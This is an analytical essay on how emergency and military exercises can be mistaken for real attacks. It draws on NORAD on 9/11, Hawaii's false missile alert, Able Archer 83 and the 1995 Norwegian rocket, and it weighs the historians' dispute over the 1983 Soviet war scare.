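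On 11 September 2001, NORAD was holding an exercise that simulated a Russian bomber attack. According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, air traffic controllers in Boston telephoned NORAD's north-eastern sector at 8:37 a.m. to say that hijackers had taken an airliner and to ask for fighters. The person who answered asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The caller said it was not an exercise or a test. Major Kevin Nasypany, who ran the sector's operations floor that morning, later told *Vanity Fair* that he first thought somebody had started the exercise early, because its script included a hijacking.

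The confusion probably caused little delay. NORAD's commander told the Commission that it took about 30 seconds to adjust, and the Commission found that the extra staff on duty for the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response. But the sector had only about nine minutes between that call and the first crash into the World Trade Center, so a longer misunderstanding would have mattered.

The controller's answer settled the question because people normally say "this is not an exercise" only when it is true. If exercise scripts had regularly contained those words, the sector would have learned nothing from the answer. The wording of the Hawaii recording convinced one officer that a drill was real, and if supervisors had kept using it, the others might have learned to ignore the same words in a real attack.

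### Designing the markings and the cancellation

The simplest rule for wording is to reserve some phrases for real events. KALW's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) reported that the FCC recommended dropping "this is not a drill" from drills. Oliveira proposed replacing it with "this is a drill" and keeping "exercise, exercise, exercise" at the start and end of the message.

Every part of a drill message should be marked as an exercise, because an officer can miss markings at both the beginning and the end. Hawaii's annual hurricane exercise similarly puts the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" on all its communications. Oliveira also wanted officers to repeat instructions aloud. If an officer has to say "exercise" back to the caller before touching the alert software, the caller will know at once whether he missed it.

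The planner also has to decide who knows about the drill in advance. Wiley said other emergency agencies normally schedule their drills and hold unannounced ones only in special circumstances. A surprise drill shows better how officers would react to a real call, but only the people being tested need to be surprised. The planner can give the supervisor on duty the exact time in writing, and Hawaii began requiring advance notice to supervisors after the false alert. The supervisor also needs a separate line to Pacific Command, in case a real warning arrives during the drill.

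Oliveira recommended against holding drills at shift changes. This would have prevented the confusion over who was in charge, but the midnight supervisor was right that officers should be ready for a real attack during a shift change. A planner could still hold such a drill with a supervisor beside the terminal and the officers working on a separate practice computer, which both Oliveira and Hara wanted the agency to have.

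After the false alert, the agency required two officers to log in and approve every message, including tests, so that one officer who mistook a drill for a real attack could not send an alert alone. The FCC also recommended that the confirmation question name the message about to go out, to help officers notice if they had selected the wrong one.

Before a drill starts, planners should choose the event code for a cancellation and load its text into the same system that would send the alert. McGinnis stressed that a correction should go out over every channel that carried the false alert, as well as on social media. The plan should also name someone on each shift who can send the cancellation without asking permission.

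The correction that Hawaii eventually sent to phones would have been a good message to prepare in advance: "False Alert. There is no missile threat or danger to the State of Hawaii." It told people that the alert was wrong and that they were safe. "This is a drill" would have been a poor correction because the alert had just said the opposite.

A cancellation can also do harm. If staff sent an all-clear by mistake during a real attack, people would leave shelter as the missile arrived. A cancellation therefore also needs two people's approval, and a quick check with whoever would know of a real launch. In 2018 that check would have taken very little time, since Pacific Command already knew there was no missile. Staff can rehearse these steps by ending each drill with a test cancellation.

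## Allowing for outside observers: what happened during Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in a command-post exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and American signals intelligence later indicated that some were preparing to use nuclear weapons of their own. Soviet commanders were outside observers, unlike the duty officers in Hawaii, who worked for the same agency as the supervisor who made up the missile attack in their drill. The commanders had to judge Able Archer from intercepted messages and spies' reports, and they had reasons to doubt anything NATO told them.

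Relations between the two sides were poor that autumn after a series of events described in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020). On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. In late October the United States invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada after a communist-led coup. American Pershing II missiles were due to arrive in West Germany within weeks, and a Soviet missile-defence commander called them a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple".

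### A rehearsal of nuclear war

Every autumn NATO held a series of exercises called Autumn Forge, which ended with Able Archer. The earlier exercises used real troops. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) reports that in 1983 American aircraft flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe in about 170 missions. The largest of the exercises, Reforger, included eight days of Atlantic crossings under radio silence. Able Archer then picked up the simulated war at the point where it turned nuclear, and headquarters staff played it out on paper and over the radio.

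The script called NATO "Blue" and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact "Orange". According to the National Security Archive, the fictional crisis began with a change of leadership in the Kremlin in February 1983, and the new leaders were soon fighting proxy wars. Orange then invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. On 4 November it attacked NATO across Europe, and two days later it began using chemical weapons. These events were background, so the staff were already losing the war when play began on 7 November.

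The officer playing NATO's supreme commander asked that day for political guidance on nuclear weapons. On 8 November he requested permission to use a few against fixed targets in Orange's satellite countries. Small staffs in Washington and London helped play the political authorities, who approved the request that evening. Blue "fired" the weapons the next morning. Orange kept advancing, so the commander asked for more, and Blue carried out a second round on 11 November. The exercise then ended on schedule.

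As part of the simulation, one group of American staff moved to an alternate war headquarters and put on helmets, gas masks and chemical suits. Participants repeatedly called B-52 bomber flights "strikes", which suggested the bombers were delivering nuclear weapons. The US Air Force's report on the exercise called this an obvious slip of the tongue, but warned that it could feed speculation if somebody made it on an insecure line.

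The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes a British intelligence report from March 1984, which says that for the 1983 exercise NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. Headquarters also sent more messages to the units below them. In earlier years, the imaginary forces had been at general alert from the start. This time, messages sent before the exercise moved them from normal readiness through each stage of alert. An eavesdropper who knew the pattern of previous years would have heard unfamiliar messages in an order that resembled a real mobilization.

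Other changes made the exercise milder. SHAPE, the NATO headquarters that ran it, later said there was less nuclear play than in previous years because the scenario began at a lower level of crisis. The Air Force report also records that the supreme commander decided before the exercise to reduce the nuclear exchange.

It is harder to establish whether any troops took part. In *War Scare* (Jones and Barrass, 2017), an exchange of letters, Nate Jones of the National Security Archive says that soldiers practised nuclear-release procedures in the field near three West German towns. Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, replies that none of Jones's examples has a firm date and that people often confuse Able Archer with the field exercises before it. He accepts that units may have dispersed launchers or loaded dummy bombs to show that they could carry out their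 orders. Even a command-post exercise needs someone to receive the orders, and a spy outside an airbase would see only the dummy bomb being loaded.

### Which leaders took part

The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that the original scenario included the president and gave major roles to the US defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Heads of government did not take part in the exercise, although some accounts say they did. Miles checked the engagement diary of Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, and found that she spent two of the five days in Bonn with the West German chancellor. NATO's supreme commander did not take part either, and his deputy played his role.

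It is less certain that anyone had to remove the leaders from the plan. That claim comes from an interview that Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, gave about six years later. He said officials had worried that an exercise with the real leaders could alarm the Russians, so he and Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, had agreed on "some very obvious missing players". The president, the vice-president and the Joint Chiefs stayed out.

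Weinberger told the same interviewer that he remembered nothing about it. SHAPE's chief historian, Gregory Pedlow, wrote that nobody had planned to involve national leaders. McFarlane's account is plausible, since American officials had asked for more senior players from Washington after another NATO exercise in March 1983. But the documents Jones had obtained by 2013 mentioned only a small Joint Chiefs staff, so the main evidence for a late withdrawal is McFarlane's memory.

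Leaving leaders out of an exercise is an easy precaution, but it reassures a rival only if the rival can see that they are absent. Soviet diplomats could read in the newspapers that Thatcher was in Bonn, but they could not easily confirm that Reagan was absent from a secret exercise. For his absence to reassure Moscow, planners would have had to put him somewhere public.

### Why sources give different starting dates

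SHAPE and the US Air Force date the start of Able Archer to 7 November, when the headquarters began taking part. The British report gives 2 November, and Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Forces in Europe, gave 3 November. The earlier dates probably include the preliminary alert messages, and the scripted fighting that began on 4 November adds to the confusion. Barrass prefers 2 November because some Soviet forces went on higher alert that day on the orders of the Soviet General Staff.

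If the exercise began on 7 November, Soviet aircraft were on alert five days before any NATO officer asked for a nuclear weapon. Their commanders must have been reacting to the exercise they expected or to the preliminary messages, not to the rehearsed nuclear release. A planner who takes precautions only on the official days of an exercise may therefore start too late.

### The Soviet alert

Much of the public detail about the alert comes from a memo that Perroots wrote in January 1989, as he retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The State Department's *Appendix A Editorial Note*, published in 2021, printed all of it except a short passage near the end. The department has since deleted those pages from its official history. According to the National Security Archive, it told the Washington Post that it did this because the courts had upheld a decision to withhold the information.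 The CIA still won't release the original, so historians have to rely on a transcription of a memo written five years after the events.

According to Perroots, the Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert on the evening of 2 November. Enlarged teams manned their command posts around the clock. Regiments had orders to arm one squadron each and hold it at 30 minutes' readiness to "destroy first-line enemy targets". If the order applied to every regiment, it put at least 108 aircraft on alert.

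One squadron, at Neuruppin, asked to fly without its radar-jamming pods because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts took this to mean that the crews were loading weapons for a real war, in a combination they had never loaded before.

The Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland also went on alert, on the orders of the head of the Soviet air force. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, reported that the alert "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

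Soviet commanders also secretly halted almost all flying. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which began reviewing the episode in 1989, dated the halt to 4–10 November and thought its purpose was probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat. Reconnaissance continued, with more than 36 intelligence flights, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. The board's list of Soviet measures also includes moving nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. Censors have blacked out the lines around that item, so it isn't clear how many units did this.

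The alert was limited. Two senior CIA officials who answered Perroots's memo wrote that no other Soviet strategic forces had adopted such a posture. Miles found that some intercontinental missile bases raised their alert level, but never near the level needed for war, and that commanders there said the reason was the national holiday on 7 November. PFIAB thought the alert had ended by 11 November, while Miles says it ended on the 9th. Historians still disagree about whether the Soviet leaders feared an attack.

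### Perroots's advice, and what he did not know

Perroots read the NSA's first report, which covered only East Germany, on the morning of 5 November. He told General Billy Minter, the commander of US Air Forces in Europe, that the activity was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether they should make more American aircraft ready for combat. Perroots said the evidence didn't justify it and that they would watch carefully.

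He gave this advice with large gaps in his knowledge, as this comparison shows:

| Date | NATO's exercise | Soviet forces | What Perroots knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Preliminary phase, in the British dating | Alert begins in East Germany and Poland | Soviet radio-interception units had stayed in the field after Autumn Forge |
| 5 November | Simulated NATO alert | Armed aircraft at 30 minutes' readiness, almost no flying | The alert in East Germany |
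| 7 November | Headquarters begin to play | Flying still halted, on a national holiday | No sign yet of the halt |
| About 9 November | First simulated nuclear weapons used | Armed fighters on air-defence alert | Photographs of those fighters |
| 2 December | Over | Back to normal | The nuclear preparations in Poland |

The report on Poland was not available to him at the time because its source was too sensitive. The centre in West Germany that processed warnings for the air force did not even receive such reports electronically. The halt in flying went unnoticed because each quiet day had an innocent explanation. Two days without flights ran into a weekend, and the holiday fell on the Monday.

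Perroots also knew nothing at the time of Project RYaN, a Soviet intelligence effort to detect preparations for a surprise attack. After the KGB officer Oleg Gordievsky defected in 1985, Perroots learned from Gordievsky's reports that analysts in Moscow had expected the West to attack from a stage of alert called State Orange. When Perroots advised Minter, American forces in Europe were simulating that stage. Several bases, including his own at Ramstein, were also practising readying combat aircraft. A real American alert would have been very hard to distinguish from the attack those analysts had predicted.

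Perroots admitted in his memo that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given if he had known everything at the time. Fuller intelligence would have made the Soviet alert look more threatening and could have led him to give more dangerous advice. PFIAB's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) concluded that the officers in charge had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance". The CIA officials who answered him accepted that another officer in his place might have recommended an alert, with serious consequences.

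Planners should not leave this decision to one officer's instinct. They can tell commanders beforehand what reactions to expect from a rival, and require anyone who wants to raise real readiness to consult someone who sees all the intelligence. They can also set in advance the level of foreign reaction at which they will suspend the exercise. Able Archer ran to its planned end while the Soviet alert was under way, partly because nobody in charge understood how large the alert was.

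If commanders presume that a rival is only reacting to their exercise, the rival could use that presumption as cover for an attack. Commanders therefore need a short list of rival actions that the exercise would not explain. They can also schedule the exercise for a date when those actions would be easier to see. Perroots suggested moving the exercise away from the 7 November holiday because, when the two coincided, he could not tell an ordinary day off from a secret halt in flying.

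### Why an observer cannot take an exercise at its word

An intelligence officer learns very little from being told that an exercise is under way, because a government preparing an attack would say the same thing. In 1968, as Miles notes, the Soviet Union used Warsaw Pact exercises as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia to suppress the Prague Spring reforms. In February 2022 Russia sent troops to Belarus for a joint exercise that was due to end on the 20th. The troops stayed, and on the 24th Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus.

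Soviet officers expected NATO to use an exercise as cover for an attack, as their own war plans had long envisaged doing against NATO. According to the board's findings in the State Department volume, when the Warsaw Pact practised defending itself against a surprise attack, its scenarios always had NATO attack out of a large training manoeuvre before reaching full readiness. An exercise that stopped short of full mobilization would therefore not reassure them.

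American officials had the same trouble with other countries' exercises. Weinberger recalled a North Korean exercise that alarmed him even though everybody knew it was an annual event: "What if it isn't? We've lost about five days of time." If he waited for proof, he would lose time he needed to respond to a real attack.

NATO's planners could think of Able Archer as a separate exercise with few or no troops, but outsiders saw all of Autumn Forge. In a 1990 interview, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former head of the Soviet General Staff, named Autumn Forge and Reforger as the most dangerous Western exercises. In February 1984 an article in the General Staff's confidential journal complained that the 1983 exercises were so realistic that it was difficult to tell training from preparation for a large attack. Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, had said much the same. Both men had an interest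 in portraying NATO as aggressive, but Weinberger also thought the line between training and preparation was "sometimes quite blurred". Planners therefore have to judge how a whole season of exercises looks from outside, including the troops who arrive beforehand and haven't gone home.

Words alone can't prove that an exercise isn't preparation for an attack, so actions that would undermine an attack are better evidence. An army about to attack would not send its reinforcements home on a published date or let foreign inspectors visit its units. It would also be reluctant to leave its bombs in storage where the other side could see them.

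### Giving notice of exercises and launches

European states, the United States and Canada had agreed in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead, and they could invite observers. Jones reports that 27 observers watched Reforger 83 under these arrangements. The notice requirement depended on the number of troops in the field, so it did not apply to headquarters staff rehearsing nuclear war.

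In December 1983 Colin Powell, then military assistant to the defense secretary, warned in a memo that a coming worldwide nuclear exercise could look like a sign of intent to use nuclear weapons. Jones found no similar memo about Able Archer. By the spring of 1984, according to the National Security Archive, some American officials thought it wise to warn Moscow of future nuclear exercises.

In Stockholm in 1986, the states that had signed the Helsinki Final Act agreed on stronger rules. They promised to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers when an exercise reached 17,000 troops. Each state also had to accept a limited number of inspections.

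Two further agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with nuclear forces. Since 1988 each has had to give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. In 1989 each also agreed to give two weeks' notice of one major exercise a year involving strategic bombers. This second agreement is more relevant to Able Archer, but it does not cover a NATO exercise in which headquarters staff only simulate the bombers.

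The Vienna Document of 1990 replaced the Stockholm rules, and states have revised it several times, most recently in 2011. It is a political commitment, not a treaty, and requires notice of exercises with 9,000 troops or more. It has a large exemption for exercises held without warning to the troops involved, which governments need not announce until they begin. Russia has used this exemption for large snap exercises.

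In early 2022 Russia said that its exercise in Belarus was below the Vienna Document's limits, while NATO expected up to 30,000 Russian troops there. Ukraine used the document's procedure to ask Russia to explain the forces near its border, and Russia did not answer. Since 2023 Russia has also withheld the yearly information on its forces that the document requires. The document formally remains in force, but it now does little to help other countries judge Russian exercises. Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to observe the 1988 agreement on missile launches, even though it had suspended the New START treaty on nuclear arms.

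Advance notice of an exercise gives observers a plan to compare with what they see. If troops stay past the announced date, or a government refuses to answer a question it has promised to answer, observers have a specific reason for alarm. Notice doesn't prove that an exercise is harmless, and it could not have stopped the invasion of Ukraine. It is most useful between governments that fear an accidental war and don't intend to start one.

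### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

A notice can also get lost inside the government that receives it. On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a large rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks beforehand, but the message never reached the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. The rocket looked to them like a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the device that connects a Russian president to his commanders, for the first time. Officers tracked the rocket for several minutes before concluding that it was heading out to sea and posed no threat to Russia.

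Specialists disagree about how dangerous those minutes were. A nuclear war was unlikely to begin with a single rocket, although some planners feared that one high-altitude explosion could blind the radars before a larger attack. Relations with the West were also much better than in 1983.

The 1988 agreement did not apply to a Norwegian research rocket, but Norway gave notice anyway. The weak point was the relay of that notice from the foreign ministry to the radar station. The sender can't control the relay, but it can ask for confirmation that the crews on duty have the message, and it can send the message again on the day of the launch. The notice should also describe what the crews will see on their screens, including the rocket's direction and maximum height. The receiving government can test the relay by asking a radar crew on an ordinary day which launches it expects that week.

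## Judging whether an exercise was a near miss: the dispute over Able Archer 83

Planners need to know how dangerous an exercise was before they change it to make it safer. In 1984, American intelligence analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had not feared an attack during Able Archer 83, but in 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the fear had probably been real. Everybody accepts that some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Historians still argue about whether Soviet leaders thought NATO might attack under cover of the exercise, and whether they came close to striking first.

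### Project RYaN and Oleg Gordievsky

Project RYaN, the Soviet effort to detect a surprise attack, took its name from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, ordered it in two secret speeches in the spring of 1981. According to texts that the National Security Archive (2018) published from the former KGB archive in Ukraine, he told his officers not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, attended the second speech. Andropov succeeded him in November 1982.

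In February 1983 Moscow sent KGB stations abroad a list of things to watch for, and warned that NATO would probably disguise an attack as manoeuvres or training. Officers were to find out where Western leaders would shelter, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. A later list, which Miles found in East German files, included unusually full car parks in Washington and the mass slaughter of livestock. The KGB hoped a computer could weigh all this evidence. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes a model with 40,000 weighted factors, which calculated that Soviet power would fall to 45% of American power by 1984.

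Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, linked RYaN to Able Archer. In a book with the historian Christopher Andrew, he recalled an urgent telegram from Moscow about an alert at American bases. He couldn't remember whether he had seen it on 8 or 9 November 1983. He concluded that Moscow feared the exercise might be the first stage of a nuclear strike.

### Two American assessments

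Fritz Ermarth, the senior American intelligence officer for the Soviet Union, wrote the main assessment in May 1984. He concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. He thought Soviet talk of war was mostly propaganda to discredit American policy and encourage peace movements abroad. His best argument was that Moscow had raised readiness only in selected air units, whereas a government expecting a nuclear attack would have readied far more of its forces. He later said the Soviets were "just rattling their pots and pans". A second estimate in August 1984 reached the same conclusion.

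The advisory board reopened the question in 1989, read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews. Jones and colleagues quote its finding that there was "little doubt" the Soviets were genuinely worried by Able Archer. The board also thought that at least some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike hidden by the exercise. Miles points to a more cautious passage, where the board wrote that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" and that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge.

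Much of the board's criticism was about method. In extracts that the State Department printed, the board complained that the 1984 analysts had chosen one explanation and explained away the facts that did not fit. The analysts had admitted they were unsure how the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, made its decisions. They had not studied in detail how Soviet officers might have read recent NATO exercises. They also had not said what precautions they would expect from a frightened Soviet Union, so they had no standard for calling the air alert too small.

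The board acknowledged that its criticism drew on information nobody had in 1984, most of which came from Gordievsky after he defected. By 1988 the intelligence agencies had themselves accepted that some Soviet leaders had come to believe a surprise nuclear attack was possible even without a crisis. However, the Defense Intelligence Agency still thought the power struggle in Moscow explained most of what Soviet forces had done.

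President Reagan was unsure too. A week after the exercise he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them. In June 1984 he read a CIA memo on the Soviet measures and called the events "really scary". But Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, recalled in 1988 that Reagan had thought the Soviets were either irrationally afraid or pretending to be, and that he saw no reason to change course in either case.

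### The case for danger

Nate Jones, who led the campaign to declassify the board's report, argues that Soviet officials feared Able Archer might be a real attack in disguise. The best evidence for this is that, according to American intercepts, their forces made preparations in Poland for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The board wrote that it had previously seen such measures only in actual crises. The State Department's historians left the motive open, but wrote that the Soviet military had "unquestionably" reacted differently to Able Archer than to earlier NATO exercises.

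Some Soviet missile commanders support Jones. Colonel General Viktor Yesin, who was responsible for medium-range SS-20 missiles at rocket forces headquarters, said that his and other nuclear forces went on "combat alert". Headquarters received news of the exercise every six or eight hours. Yesin was confident that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, was in the protected central command post at the climax of the exercise. He said that senior officers were nervous but that his own forces never got close to a launch.

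Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defence industry, recalled that his department of the Communist Party's Central Committee regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty at night. He was describing several years, not specifically the week of Able Archer in November.

If Soviet leaders had wrongly become convinced that an attack was coming, they would have had a plan for striking first and little time to reconsider. General Valentin Varennikov wrote that Zapad 83, a Soviet exercise of the same year, rehearsed a pre-emptive strike in response to reliable information that an enemy had decided on a surprise attack. Andropov thought that the new Pershing II missiles would be able to reach Soviet territory in about six minutes.

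### The case against, and the limits of RYaN

Mark Kramer, a historian of the Cold War, called the episode a "non-crisis". Miles agrees and has made the fullest case for this view, drawing on the archives of former Warsaw Pact states and interviews with Soviet officers. He accepts that 1983 was tense and that Andropov worried about war by miscalculation, but denies that Soviet leaders mistook Able Archer for an attack or considered a pre-emptive strike.

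Miles first argues that RYaN was not ready to raise an alarm. The KGB ran it from a research institute, and the Warsaw Pact's intelligence services did not agree on the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told his East German colleagues that "the central and fundamental decisions" still had to be taken. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, dismissed it as a "burdensome waste of time".

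This is good evidence that no Soviet leader would have launched missiles because of a warning from RYaN's computer, but weaker evidence about whether the leaders were afraid, because RYaN also used ordinary spies. According to the National Security Archive, Kryuchkov also told Wolf in October 1983 that some KGB officers abroad were already reporting on the indicators every two weeks. The board thought such reports increased the anxiety that had prompted the orders.

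The KGB stations' reports don't show what the officers who wrote them believed. Gordievsky said that they had to pass on alarming information even when they doubted it, and that intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously. Such reports could therefore build up in Moscow even though few of the people sending or receiving them were worried.

### Knowing the script

The Warsaw Pact knew a good deal about the exercise. In September 1983 East Germany's defence minister told the country's leader, Erich Honecker, that it would run as in previous years. An East German military study described the scenario, including the nuclear phase, and explained that the escalation served the aims of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the world. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. Afterwards, Czechoslovak military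 intelligence wrote little more than a page about Able Archer.

These documents show that the allies were calm, but they are weaker evidence about Moscow. Miles himself describes relations between the KGB and the allied services as sometimes mistrustful. The East German study's title also names a related exercise, Wintex/Cimex 83, although Miles says the study covers both. The minister's briefing came too early to take account of anything NATO did in November, when its staff used new message formats and simulated the early stages of an alert.

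An officer who suspected a trick would need more than knowledge of the exercise's script to be reassured. He would need a sign that an exercise could not produce. Gelii Batenin, who served on the Soviet General Staff, said the Soviets listened to the hourly test signal on the network that NATO would use to release nuclear weapons, and believed they would recognize a real order. If he was right, this is better evidence of Soviet confidence than any knowledge of the script.

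Miles also points to a false alarm six weeks earlier, on 26 September, when a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged the report false, and the General Staff accepted his decision at once. Miles argues that commanders who lived in fear of attack would have challenged him. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, thinks we may learn more from this incident than from Able Archer about how stable the two sides were in a crisis. But the General Staff may have accepted Petrov's decision because it distrusted the satellite system, which was only a year old.

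### Witnesses whom both sides quote

Both sides rely on some of the same witnesses but tend to quote different parts of their testimony. Miles quotes Yesin as saying that Soviet commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and not planning a nuclear attack. The National Security Archive's version of the quote adds that they "couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of one. Yesin was describing commanders who thought an attack unlikely but took precautions anyway, which fits neither a war scare nor complete calm.

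In July 1981 Andropov told Erich Mielke, East Germany's security minister, that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. Miles takes this as a sign of Andropov's confidence, but in the Archive's translation Andropov then added, "Maybe I am wrong."

Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that the leadership never expected a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. But he called Andropov a "probable exception" among the leaders he had served, because Andropov, as head of the KGB, believed the Reagan administration was preparing for war.

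Most other Soviet testimony supports Miles. General Andrian Danilevich, the General Staff's chief adviser on nuclear doctrine, remembered great tension in 1983 but no "war scare". Batenin recalled no tenser time since the Cuban missile crisis but did not fear imminent war. Georgii Kornienko, then first deputy foreign minister, said the exercise never came to his attention.

The name "Able Archer" may have confused some of the Soviet officers who were interviewed later. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev did not remember it, though he thought Autumn Forge, the larger series of NATO exercises that included it, was dangerous. An officer who had worried about the exercises as a whole could deny having been worried if the interviewer asked only about Able Archer. This doesn't explain the statements of Danilevich and Batenin, who were talking about the general mood.

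### What the air force alert proves

Ermarth and Miles think the alert was too small to show fear of an attack. Miles also reads it partly as a message to Washington that Soviet forces were ready. Both sides often mobilized some forces when the other held a large exercise, so a commander might have ordered the alert out of fear or merely as a precaution.

Military forces can go on alert even when their leaders do not expect an attack, as the American false alarm of 3 June 1980 shows. Bomber crews started their engines, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had ruled out an attack. A Soviet analyst who saw either event might easily have concluded that American leaders expected war.

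A routine response to an exercise would not explain some features of the Soviet alert, such as the nuclear preparations in Poland. Commanders also kept their halt in flying secret. If they had wanted to send Washington a message, they would have made the halt easier to see, so at least that part of the alert fits a real military precaution better than a signal.

Still, a commander who put the chance of an attack at only one in a hundred might well arm some aircraft as a precaution, because he would lose them all if an attack caught them unprepared. In his memo, General Leonard Perroots wrote that the head of the Soviet air force ordered the alert in Poland, and he did not mention Andropov or the Politburo. The alert is therefore fairly good evidence that some senior officers took the possibility of an attack seriously, but it is poor evidence that the political leaders expected one.

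Some accounts claim more than the documents support. Jones and Hoffman wrote in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that fighter-bombers in East Germany were on alert "loaded with nuclear bombs". In the main source, Perroots's memo, the phrase about nuclear preparations refers to the air army in Poland. For East Germany, his analysts inferred only that one squadron was loading weapons for war, and Perroots did not say the weapons were nuclear. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) is right that this does not prove the aircraft carried live nuclear weapons.

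Miles's argument from timing is harder to judge. He says the alert ended on 9 November, the day NATO's staff simulated firing their first nuclear weapons. If Soviet commanders had feared that the exercise was cover for an attack, that would have been a strange time to end the alert. But the board thought the halt in flying lasted until 10 November, and American photographs from around the 9th still showed fully armed fighters on alert at an East German base. Miles takes his date mainly from an interview with Yesin and from two other historians, while the board worked from intelligence files that censors have largely blacked out. If his date is right, his argument is strong. A later date would not prove that the commanders were afraid, because a routine alert might also last as long as the exercise.

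### What silence in the archives can prove

The Politburo met on 15 November, four days after the exercise ended, and again on 24 November. Kramer found that the first meeting dealt with domestic affairs and the second mainly with the economy, along with some foreign policy. Able Archer does not appear in either record. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, also said the matter had never reached the Politburo.

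A missing record is good evidence only if the event would normally have left one. The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner on 1 September, and a record of that meeting survives. Soviet leaders would surely have met as well if they had believed that a nuclear attack was imminent. Soviet doctrine also required them to take part in any decision to strike first.

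Jones and his colleagues reply that Andropov was seriously ill and governed from his hospital bed, so the important conversations may never have reached the minutes. Miles adds that the men Andropov would have called in are largely the ones who later denied there was a scare. Andropov's bodyguards said no emergency visits took place, which counts against a secret crisis meeting but doesn't rule out a telephone call or a short conversation during an ordinary visit.

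The American records show that silence in top-level documents proves little about events lower down. According to Jones and colleagues, the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the president, mentioned neither Able Archer nor the Soviet reaction while the exercise was under way. A historian who had only those briefs might conclude that no Soviet alert took place. Similarly, the Politburo's silence makes a decision to attack very unlikely, but generals could have been anxious that week without the Politburo recording it.

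The KGB has never generally opened its archives to scholars, and much other Soviet material is also inaccessible. Torigian warns against filling the gap with American files. Those files can show what Soviet aircraft did and how American analysts interpreted it, but the analysts' interpretations don't prove what Soviet leaders feared.

### How much rests on Gordievsky

Miles counts four published versions of Gordievsky's story, all based on his memory, and says that they make up most of the evidence for a near war. Later writers cited one another, which made it seem that there were many witnesses rather than one. Nobody has found the telegram Gordievsky described, and KGB officers who served in Washington do not remember one like it. Kramer suggests that KGB informants passed on rumours about the exercise and that Gordievsky misread the result.

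Other evidence supports some of what Gordievsky said. Andropov's speeches and Kryuchkov's conversations with the East Germans confirm that RYaN existed and that the KGB was looking for signs of a first strike. American intelligence learned of the Soviet alert independently, from intercepts. As Perroots stressed, Gordievsky knew nothing about it.

Miles overstates Gordievsky's influence on Perroots when he writes that Gordievsky's revelations, not new information about Soviet forces, changed the general's mind years later. Perroots wrote that the report on Poland, which reached him in December 1983, had already made the picture "much more ominous". He then spent six months raising the subject with colleagues. Gordievsky's fuller account, which reached American agencies in the autumn of 1985, made Perroots more worried.

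Gordievsky is the only source for the claim that Moscow told its spies during the exercise that a nuclear attack might be starting, and for much of the detail about how the KGB expected NATO to use Able Archer. He himself did not believe in the threat. According to Perroots, Gordievsky told his debriefers in 1985 that the alarm might have been a political ploy within the Soviet leadership.

### Records removed from the official history

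In November 2025 the Washington Post disclosed that the State Department had removed 15 pages about Able Archer from its official history of American foreign policy. According to the Daily Beast's *State Department Deletes Records About Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, the department put the volume online in 2021, but it disappeared from the website in 2022 and returned in January 2025 without the pages. A short note says that 15 pages are missing but gives no reason.

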